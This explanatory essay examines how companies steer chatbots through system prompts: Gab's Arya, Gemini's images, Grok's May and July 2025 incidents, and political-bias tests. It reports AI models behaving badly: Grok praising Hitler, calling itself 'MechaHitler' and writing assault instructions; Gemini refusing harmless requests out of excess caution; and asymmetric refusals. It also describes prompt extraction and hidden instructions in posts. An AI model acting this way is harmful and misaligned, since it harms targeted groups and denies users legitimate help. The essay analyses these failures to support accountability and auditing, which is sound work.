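Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched a chatbot platform in early 2024 with 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler. The default character, Arya, listed its instructions when users sent it messages designed to extract them. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that Gab told Arya it believed the "Holocaust narrative" was exaggerated, climate change was a scam and the 2020 election was rigged, and that it opposed vaccines. HeartyBeast posted a longer copy of the instructions on a discussion forum, in which Gab also told Arya to present multiple viewpoints on any topic. That instruction is hard to reconcile with the list of beliefs, which is much more specific.

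These lines were authorized. Gab's owner, Andrew Torba, built the chatbot to counter what he regarded as the hostile worldview of mainstream AI, according to the Antisemitism Research Center. None of these accounts describes Arya raising vaccines when people asked about sport. That could be because fewer people were watching Arya than Grok, but the wording of its prompt may also have kept it on topic. Arya's "You believe climate change is a scam" gives the model an opinion to use when the climate comes up, whereas Grok's "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses" applies to every answer.

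In February 2024, users found that the image generator in Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Nazi era. Google stopped it from making pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained on Google's blog that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, but the tuning had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had, over time, become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

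"Tuning" usually means further training, which alters the model, whereas xAI described an edit to a prompt. Raghavan's explanation did not mention a system prompt, but users at the time were circulating what looked like a hidden instruction to specify different genders and ethnicities whenever a request for people left them out. If it was genuine, a prompt was partly responsible and Google was using "tuned" loosely. The excessive caution is easier to attribute to training, since a fixed instruction doesn't grow stricter over time. Google began restoring pictures of people only in late August, with a new image model. It had reputational reasons to move slowly, but the six-month delay suggests that deleting one line would not have solved the problem.

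| Case | Who made the change | Who exposed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab's Arya, 2024 | The company, on purpose | Users and reporters who extracted the prompt | No known end |
| Gemini's images, 2024 | Google, on purpose, without foreseeing the errors | Users who saw the pictures | About three weeks, then a six-month pause |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unnamed person who bypassed review, by xAI's account | Users and reporters who saw the replies | Some hours, 29 at most |

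People outside the company exposed the steering in each case, as they had in February 2025 with the line protecting Musk and Trump. The more absurd the answers, the faster this happened. Grok's replies about baseball drew attention within a day. If its line on South Africa had taken effect only when people asked about South Africa, it might have stayed in the prompt for months, since each answer would have looked like an ordinary opinion or mistake. Gab had no reason to withdraw its instructions, because they were working as planned. Its chatbot, Arya, began answering tagged posts on X in July 2025 and was soon producing tens of thousands of replies, according to Blue Square Alliance's *Gab AI*.

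### What xAI promised and what it left out

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, attributed the replies to "an unauthorized modification" that made Grok "provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said that this violated its internal policies and core values, and that whoever did it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and to set up a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised a log of changes, according to TechCrunch's *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

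The monitoring team addresses the most obvious failure, that a public bot posted nonsense until its users complained. Publishing the prompt is a weaker remedy for an unauthorized edit, because an employee who evades review is unlikely to post the change on GitHub. The public file would have looked normal on 14 May unless xAI had copied it automatically from the live product. The Decoder reports that when someone called for xAI to be open about its other means of control as well, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

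xAI did not release the wording of the edit. Without it, nobody outside can tell whether the author meant to affect every reply or wrote a narrow instruction badly. The company also did not say who the author was, how that person got round the review, when xAI reversed the change, or who deleted the replies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI gave no word on what had happened to the staff involved. CNN and The Conversation both attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company, but it isn't in the statement. Grok used it in a joking reply that VentureBeat quotes.

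Three months after the February change, one person acting alone could still add a political instruction to the live prompt, so any steps xAI had taken since then were not enough to prevent it. The company did not explain why.

Marlow Stern of *Rolling Stone* asked Grok whether Musk had made the unauthorised change. Grok doubted it, because the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". That reasoning is sound, though Grok's answer is not evidence of who made the change. An "unauthorised" change is one that skipped the company's procedure, and the checks xAI promised apply to employees who skip it. They would not stop an owner from having the same line approved, as Gab's owner could do from the start.

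## Instructions about tone: Grok in July 2025

An instruction about tone can also change the opinions a model expresses, because tone and opinion are correlated in the text it learns from. Such an instruction can look harmless next to an order to treat "white genocide" as real, since it specifies no subject or conclusion. But people who boast of offending the politically correct are more likely than most writers to insult some group, and a model told to adopt their tone becomes more likely to do so too.

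### How manner changes content

A simplified way to picture this is to treat the model as imitating a mixture of writers. Let *k* stand for a kind of writer, with *s*, *c* and *y* again standing for the system prompt, everything else in front of the model, and the answer. Then

P(*y* | *s*, *c*) = Σ P(*k* | *s*, *c*) × P(*y* | *k*, *c*)

where the sum runs over every kind of writer. A tone instruction changes the mixture, P(*k* | *s*, *c*), and the opinions change with it. Suppose that bigots normally make up 0.1% of the mixture, and 2% once the company asks for a writer who enjoys giving offence. Suppose also that half of the bigots' replies to some thread would be hateful and nobody else's would (all these figures are invented). Hateful replies then go from 500 in a million to 10,000, although the company never mentioned any group.

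Telling a model to match the tone of a post gives other people's words more influence over its replies. A polite question gets a polite reply, but a post full of racial abuse pulls the model towards writing like the kind of person who writes racial abuse. In a private chat only one user sees the result, whereas on X anyone who joins a thread can help set the tone of a reply that everyone can read.

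The effect can also grow as the model writes, because its own words become part of the text it continues. The blogger thezvi describes in *No, Grok, No* how a model that has produced a hateful sentence then predicts what someone who wrote that sentence would write next.

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, looked for such effects in more than a million posts from conversations with Grok on X between March and October 2025. They used software to detect toxic language in Grok's replies, then read all 366 (0.09%) that it flagged. The toxicity clustered around role-play requests and abusive language from users. One user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok swore back but gave a factual explanation about muscle proteins, so a model can copy a user's language without adopting a new opinion.

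The software found no attacks on ethnic or religious groups, even though the period includes 8 July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them, and they sampled July more lightly than most months. Their count is therefore an unreliable measure of how often Grok posted hate speech that week.

### From Musk's complaints to "MechaHitler"

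On 17 June, Musk complained about Grok's answer on right-wing violence. Four days later, he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok. Czopek found false claims among the replies, including that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. On 4 July, Musk said that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

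On the evening of 6 July, xAI published a rewritten prompt for the bot. It included the presumption against media opinion and an instruction that answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were "well substantiated".

Some of Grok's replies had already become more partisan. TechCrunch's *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* describes two exchanges, including the one in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental". In the other, which thezvi reproduces, somebody had written that films become hard to enjoy "once you know". One user asked Grok what there was to know, and it listed ideological bias and "anti-white stereotypes". Another asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok pointed to Jewish studio executives.

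Grok's replies on Tuesday 8 July were far worse. An account using the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had called children killed in floods in Texas "future fascists". Grok commented on the surname with a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied that people with such names kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism", CBS News reports. When asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok chose Hitler, and it later recommended rounding people up. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a 1992 video game. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that other users got Grok to write instructions for breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota, and raping him.

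xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time and deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt that evening. On Wednesday, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In a later post, which PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* quotes, he blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it.

### The lines xAI blamed

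xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July for "horrific behavior", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and gave a technical explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had changed some code that prepares the input for the bot on X. The change accidentally added a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, until the company switched the bot off. xAI said that the update was independent of the underlying language model and affected no other Grok service.

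A full copy of the statement, reposted as *groks instructies*, lists about a dozen added instructions. xAI picked out three as the cause:

- A description of Grok as plain-spoken and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- An order to work out the "tone, context and language" of a post and match them in the reply.
- An order to answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already contained.

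xAI said these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The company said it had identified the lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and run it again to see what changes. This is the right method, but xAI did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether removing the three lines ended the hateful replies or only made them rarer.

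xAI did not blame the line it had published on 6 July, although many accounts of the episode merge the two. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, for instance, describes the outdated instruction in the words of the published one. They differ in an important way. The published line allowed politically incorrect claims if there was good evidence for them. The old line had no such condition and concerned the people Grok might offend, so Grok could follow it without making any claim that evidence could support.

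### How the published line came back

xAI reversed the deletion on 15 July by restoring an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* analysis. The Verge's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* also reports that xAI had removed the instruction only briefly. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* says the instruction was in the GitHub files after that week's update, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the update seemed to have removed it.

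The most likely reason for the conflict is that xAI had several prompt files. Willison (2025) recorded edits to two of them on 15 July. The Decoder noted at the time that when Grok 4 came out on 9 July, its prompt included the permission that xAI had just removed from Grok 3's. So a reporter who checked one file could see the line disappear while it remained in another.

xAI also tightened the condition at some point that month. The Decoder quotes a revised version that requires "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". This is a sensible change, since a model reading X can find an anecdote to support almost any claim.

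### Testing xAI's explanation

The timing fits xAI's account fairly well. The Hitler posts appeared during the 16 hours, and thezvi noted that by all reports the private version of Grok had behaved normally. That suggests a fault in how the bot on X was set up, though the bot could have been running a different model.

The account explains Grok's earlier behaviour less well. When Grok criticised the Democrats, a user in the same thread said that the published prompts hadn't changed. If that was right, Grok's answers had changed before the line of 6 July, and well before the accidental update. The old instructions had presumably been in use before, and there is no record of Grok praising Hitler then. One of them, the "extremely skeptical" line, was in the published prompt in May. So the old text probably had this effect only in combination with something newer, either the rewritten prompt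 or a changed model.

Many people at the time blamed the published line. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* argues that it and the line about media bias caused the outburst. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. But the posts about Hitler came only after the accidental update, which happened about 31 hours after the line was published. xAI then put the line back, and none of the reports of its return describes a second outburst. The line is therefore unlikely to have been enough by itself.

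It may still have contributed. Wyatt Walls, who had exposed the February instruction, noted that the 6 July rewrite also removed warnings about X posts and search results. Without those warnings, a model might accept a troll's post as the substantiation that the new line required.

Musk's explanation, that users manipulated Grok, is true of many of the examples. People asked leading questions and shared the worst answers. thezvi adds that posts can contain hidden instructions that don't appear in a screenshot. But users had been trying to provoke Grok for months, so their efforts can't explain why Grok suddenly became so easy to provoke. Grok also produced some of the Nazi references without prompting, according to Engadget. Musk's explanation and xAI's are compatible, because an instruction to match the tone of a post would make users' provocations work better.

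Other observers suspected a change in the model. Solomon Messing, who studies social media and politics at New York University, told Engadget for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a shift in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He spoke before xAI published the old instructions, so he could judge only the milder line that was already public. Harwell and Tiku report in *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate* that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its launch. Read explains in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that Walls had the same suspicion. That week the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person as Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to look up Musk's opinions before answering some questions.

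Training on Musk's "divisive facts" could also have done damage. thezvi points to research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure computer code, makes it behave maliciously in other areas. There is no direct evidence that this happened to Grok.

xAI denied that the model was involved, but Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports that Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both statements can be true. An instruction to be offensive can produce antisemitic memes only if the model has already learned them, so the model may have contained the hateful material that the old instructions brought out, even if the accidental update didn't change the model.

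The outburst of 8 July therefore most plausibly had several causes. The old instructions probably triggered it, but xAI had already pushed the bot to the right and made it give more weight to X posts, and users provoked it. We don't know whether a new model also played a part.

### What evidence would settle it

Two kinds of evidence would distinguish between these explanations. One is an hourly count of hateful replies from 4 to 8 July, including deleted ones. The other is the results of rerunning each original thread many times while changing only the prompt or only the model.

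| Possible cause | When hateful replies should have jumped | What a rerun should show |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions added by accident | About 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July | Many with the old text, few without it |
| Prompt published on 6 July | That evening | Many with the new prompt alone |
| Users' provocations | As hostile posts increased | Many under every prompt, if the thread is hostile enough |
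| Changed model | Whenever xAI switched models, perhaps around 4 July | Many from the new model, even with the May prompt |

If several causes worked together, each change alone would have a small effect and the combination a large one. Reruns would have to test the changes in pairs as well as individually, and nothing in xAI's published list of three lines indicates that the company did this.

Outsiders could do part of this. The *New York Times* ran Grok's published prompts from different dates through the API, and anyone could have added the old instructions once xAI released them. But only xAI has the deleted posts, the full threads as the bot received them, and a record of which model answered.

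### What an auditor could not find on GitHub

In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could check them. Less than two months later, the line about offending people who are politically correct helped cause a serious public failure by the chatbot. Willison searched the history of the published prompts that July and found that the line had never appeared there.

xAI could have retired the old instructions before the GitHub archive began in mid-May, which would be an innocent explanation for their absence. But an auditor who tried to reconstruct the bot of 8 July from the archive would still have used the 6 July prompt without those instructions. If the replies had been mild, the auditor might have cleared the prompt and blamed the model. If they had been partisan, the auditor might have blamed the published line for everything, as many commentators did.

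Willison recommended that xAI update the archive automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. This would prevent delays and forgotten edits, but it might not have caught the July error. According to xAI, code outside the prompt file added the old instructions, so even an exact copy of the file would not have included them. To know which instructions Grok was following, an auditor needs the complete text that reached the model.

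The published history is still useful evidence of what xAI approved. It shows that the company chose the 6 July line, and roughly when. But a line's absence from GitHub doesn't prove that Grok wasn't following it. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* warned on 7 July that xAI might have made other changes out of public view, and the company confirmed within days that it had. Outsiders learned the wording of those changes only because xAI released it.

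### Was it only carelessness?

The posts of 8 July, in which Grok praised Hitler, were probably the result of a software error rather than political steering. They embarrassed xAI on the eve of a product launch, and no evidence suggests that anyone there intended them. The company apologised and repaired the fault.

xAI was careless. It says it tests the bot from end to end before releasing changes, including against the range of people who use X, but it either didn't test this update or didn't catch the problem. It says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, yet it left the bot running until after 3 p.m. In May, it had promised to have staff monitoring Grok's answers around the clock.

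But the error only revived instructions that someone at xAI had written deliberately. The published line was also deliberate. xAI posted it openly after Musk had publicly complained about Grok's politics and called for politically incorrect material.

The "politically incorrect" line was also not neutral between left and right. In American politics, the phrase usually describes statements that offend progressives. To make Grok blunter without favouring a side, xAI could have told it to state well-supported claims no matter whom they offend, which would also cover claims that anger nationalists or the religious right. Instead, xAI encouraged one kind of offence, and it did so again a week after the Hitler posts.

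## Instructions to stay balanced on contested topics

A company also steers its chatbot when it tells the model to be neutral. Someone has to decide which questions are contested, how much space each side gets and when the model should withhold its opinion, and these choices affect the answers. Most people will find this easier to accept than xAI encouraging one kind of offence. But there is no agreed definition of neutrality, and the companies and journalists who have tested chatbots for it have reached very different conclusions.

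### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic's published prompts are the most detailed public example. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviour that the company wants on political questions, and explains that the latest system prompt told Claude to follow the list. Claude should:

- avoid giving political opinions that nobody asked for;
- stay accurate and comprehensive on every topic;
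- make the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms their supporters would recognise;
- represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus;
- prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones;
- engage respectfully with a range of views, without unsolicited judgement or persuasion.

Some of these are hard to follow. "Illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" each signal a side, for instance, and no third term satisfies everybody.

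The wording had changed by the following summer. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of that model's prompt page, has versions dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November. In the July version, Anthropic tells Claude that when asked to argue for a position, it should give the best case the position's defenders would make and present it as theirs. Claude may refuse only for very extreme positions, such as those endorsing targeted political violence. It should end such pieces with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, "even for positions it agrees with". It needn't deny having opinions on contested topics, but it can decline to share them. It can also decline to answer a complex question in one word. Anthropic warns it about humour based on stereotypes, "including of majority groups". The section is identical in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude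 Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September.

The July section has no equivalent of the 2025 list's item on neutral terminology. Factual accuracy is also less prominent. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic says Claude can discuss virtually any topic "factually and objectively", but the section on balance is mostly about how Claude should present arguments.

Anthropic has also stopped supplying election results. It dropped its notice about the 2024 presidential election with Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026, according to jsynowiec, who compared Claude's prompts over time. Newer models had probably learned the result in training. Opus 5's knowledge ends in May 2026, and its prompt of 9 November does not include the results of the midterm elections held six days earlier. Instead, the prompt tells the model to give its latest information about officeholders, warn that it may be out of date, and suggest a web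 search. This avoids the risk of Claude bringing up an election in unrelated conversations, but users who keep search off won't learn from Claude who won.

### New rules around the midterms

On 30 October, four days before the midterms, Anthropic added rules about politicians, candidates and parties. Claude should treat every side with the same willingness, effort and tone, and its answers should differ only where the facts differ. If a user asks who a candidate is, Claude should describe the person's background, positions and record, favourable or not, without volunteering arguments from critics or supporters. If the user asks for a critique or a defence, Claude should provide it in full, then give the other side's strongest arguments in a few sentences.

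The distinction addresses a subtle slant. A chatbot might answer "Who is she?" about one senator with a plain biography, and about another with a biography followed by "critics say". Each answer could be accurate, but together they would favour the first senator. The rule prevents this by leaving critics out of both answers, although some readers would have found their objections useful.

In the October version, Anthropic also told Claude not to answer a voting question by pointing people to the candidate or party associated with their ideology or background. On 9 November, Anthropic softened this to a rule against basing the answer on ideology or background alone, and added a procedure for helping people decide. Claude should organise its answer on each race around the user's priorities and mention the positions of groups and writers the user trusts. It can name a candidate who fits the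 user's views, but never a party, and it should not fill out a ballot.

These instructions are dated six days after Election Day, so they may have come too late for the voters who most needed them, unless Anthropic was already using them before publication. They may be a response to how people had used Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01% included a request about whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that political conversations rose to about 10% on Election Day. People were much more likely to want help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures, where voters often know little about the options.

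The November rules also use a different idea of balance. In July, Claude was supposed to give everyone much the same overview. Under the new procedure, Claude can name different candidates to two voters, and the answers count as fair if it applied the same method to both.

### How other companies' instructions compare

xAI's published lines concern sources and tone more than the shape of the answer. Grok 4 could follow its instruction to consult sources from all parties and still announce a winner, whereas Anthropic tells Claude to add no verdict of its own on what is genuinely contested.

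OpenAI and Google don't publish their chatbots' prompts, so nobody can compare the official wording. OpenAI states in its Model Spec that it aims for ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control. Google says it designed Gemini to give balanced responses that favour no ideology. Either company could pursue these aims through its system prompt, post-training or both, and its public statements don't make clear which.

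### Training the same habit into the model

Anthropic uses both training and a system prompt to encourage political balance in Claude. In what it calls character training, the company writes descriptions of traits and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that better match them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Another is to respect "traditional values and institutions" alongside more progressive views. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the system prompt as reinforcing what training has built into the model.

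Anthropic could add its rules about candidates to the system prompt four days before an election, but that prompt doesn't affect the models that customers reach through the API, whereas character training does. Those customers don't have to keep Claude neutral and can configure it to express their own views within Anthropic's usage rules.

In the 2025 post, Anthropic concedes that the system prompt is "not a foolproof method" and that Claude may still give answers that conflict with it. The company also says the prompt can make a substantial difference, but the post gives no scores for Claude without it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research that offers some outside support for this claim, in which Andrew Hall and colleagues found that users rated a model's answers as less biased and of higher quality when it was prompted to be neutral.

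### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic measures even-handedness, meaning whether a model treats opposing political requests with equal depth, engagement and quality. Its test has four steps:

1. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. The two requests in a pair concern the same topic from opposing political perspectives.
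2. It gave the model each request separately and collected one answer to each.
3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the two answers. It judged whether they were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model had refused either request.
4. Anthropic averaged the results, giving every pair the same weight.

eWeek illustrates the method with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. One request is to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other is to argue that it weakens healthcare. Suppose that a model answers the first with three paragraphs on insurance coverage and the second with four short bullet points about premiums. Every statement could be true, but the pair would score badly because the model worked harder for one side. If it wrote three well-supported paragraphs for each, the pair would score well. A sentence beginning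 "However" in either answer would count towards the separate measure of opposing perspectives.

The November 2025 scores were:

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

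Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. Gemini came first without a system prompt and Llama came last with one, so a prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. The set-up also makes the companies hard to compare, since GPT-5 might have done better with ChatGPT's prompt, which Anthropic did not have.

The models ranked differently on the other measures. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, and Grok 4 in 34%. Opus refused 5% of requests, Grok almost none, and Llama 9%.

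Because Claude was grading its own work, Anthropic also had other models grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But Llama's score of 66% depends partly on how strictly the grader treats polite evasion. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

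In April 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October, it reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, checked five Anthropic pages and found that none gave the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the October run. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from better models and how much from a different test.

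The site also ran its own test with 36 pairs. Two judges from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 of them and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. With so few pairs, the true rates could be as low as 82%, but the results are compatible with Anthropic's. The site found a clearer asymmetry in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. When the site requested an email to a neighbour ten times for each party, Luna refused the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once.

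### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI tests how a model responds to users with different political slants. The company's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it.

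A grader, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- expressing political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than another where several views are legitimate;
- refusing to engage without good reason.

OpenAI's evaluation combines its measures of bias into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so the reduction was only about 0.03 or 0.04 points. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero.

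In OpenAI's test, neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect, which suggests that the models were more likely to go along with an angry progressive than an angry conservative. OpenAI left web search out of the test, although the choice of sources can also slant an answer.

OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this share would be fairly small even for a badly biased model. If politics made up 5.75% of ChatGPT's responses, as it did of Claude's US conversations a year later, the rate among political responses could be as high as 0.17%. That is still very low, and hard to reconcile with what the *Washington Post* found eight months later.

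### The Washington Post's test

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, written for the *Post*, Schaul (2026) asked the models behind several chatbots more than two dozen policy questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written for an earlier study. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. DeepSeek's model was almost as one-sided. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers, and the rest leaned left, according to The Decoder.

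Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. That is surprising, since its leaked 2024 prompt called climate change a scam. But the *Post* used the API and supplied its own system prompt, which may have removed Arya's conservatism if it comes mostly from Gab's prompt.

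In its system prompt, the *Post* asked for answers of no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and without the first person. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. The objection is fair because the *Post* left out the balance instructions used in Claude's app and asked for the kind of short answer that Anthropic tells Claude it may decline to give. But Gemini nearly always included both sides within the same limit, so brevity can't fully explain OpenAI's result.

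OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. Schaul had asked every question five times, found that the proportions of left- and right-leaning arguments were fairly stable, and published the code. A model grader's classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. Unless OpenAI publishes its own attempt, there is little reason to think the result was due to sampling error. But it may be weak evidence about ChatGPT itself, which has its own system prompt and writes longer answers.

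### Why the verdicts differ

| Test | What the model has to do | Who scores it | Result for OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Help each side when asked | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% even-handed |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Stay objective as the user's slant varies | GPT-5 thinking | Bias about 30% lower than in earlier models |
| Schaul, 2026 | Answer a policy question in 30 words | A reporter | 80% of answers only left-leaning |

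Some of the difference comes from the models, because the two companies tested GPT-5 in 2025 and the *Post* tested whatever model was behind ChatGPT in June 2026. But a single model could produce all three results. For example, a model might favour replacing the electoral college whenever somebody asks for its view, but write an excellent essay for either side on request. It would get full marks on Anthropic's essay tasks, while the *Post* would count its direct answer as wholly left-leaning. OpenAI's grader would penalise the direct answer for expressing an opinion and covering one side, but the penalty might be small if the tone was mild and the facts were right.

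Anthropic's test is therefore the most relevant to someone who wants help with a speech, and the *Post*'s to someone who asks a quick question and reads only the answer. Neither measures accuracy, and a balanced answer can be wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI that asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% is much worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures partly because an answer could fail in any of three ways.

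### False balance

Presenting both sides is misleading when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one of them. Anthropic's instruction to end persuasive pieces with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes creates this risk because it applies to empirical claims as well as political ones. If a user asks for a false case against vaccines, the ending usefully corrects it. But if a user asks for an essay explaining that vaccines don't cause autism, a model that follows the instruction literally has to find something to say for the other side.

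As a safeguard, Anthropic tells Claude in the October additions to state settled facts and broad consensus plainly. But this instruction appears in the passage about politicians, and Anthropic doesn't define "settled". Claude has to judge what is settled from what it learned in training, so a slant acquired there can affect which questions it presents as having two sides.

Hall told Schaul that most political questions combine facts with values. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a hard factual question, but whether the state should execute people even if it does is a question of values. A good answer can be firm about the evidence and still leave the moral choice open. It is difficult to decide when to stop presenting both sides. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for the United States using its military to conquer territory for resources, which some readers would see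 as consistent neutrality and others as lending respectability to aggression.

Many scholars go further, Schaul reports, and argue that political neutrality is impossible because a middle position is also a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told him that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. But in the earlier Dartmouth and Stanford study, 10,000 Americans saw chatbot answers and preferred neutral ones, even to those that matched their own party. That is a good reason for a company with customers in every party to aim for balance, but it doesn't establish that the balanced answers are right, since readers may also like an answer that makes a settled question look open.

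### Whose middle?

Anthropic's test mostly covers American political debates, and OpenAI took many of its topics from US party platforms. The *Post* also used American categories. It pointed out that the OpenAI and DeepSeek models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. The same answer would be conventional in the European Union, where every member state has abolished the death penalty.

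Danish researchers asked several leading models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, then placed the answers on an economic scale and a scale from libertarian to authoritarian (University of Copenhagen, 2026). They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice. A model tuned to the American centre could still fail a test like this, because Denmark's parties disagree about different things from America's.

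OpenAI says its early results suggest that the five kinds of bias are consistent across regions. That may be true of how a model expresses bias, such as by dismissing the user, but it doesn't settle which views deserve a place in a balanced answer. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test international politics and suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion. Such weights would help the company choose topics, but they would also make the standard depend on which public it asked and when.

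### Balance under political pressure

The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that the trait about traditional values shows Anthropic adjusting Claude to current political demands in the United States. The timing makes this somewhat plausible. Anthropic published its test in November 2025, four months after President Trump's order against "woke AI" in federal procurement. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had publicly accused the company of pushing liberal ideology, according to Fortune (2025).

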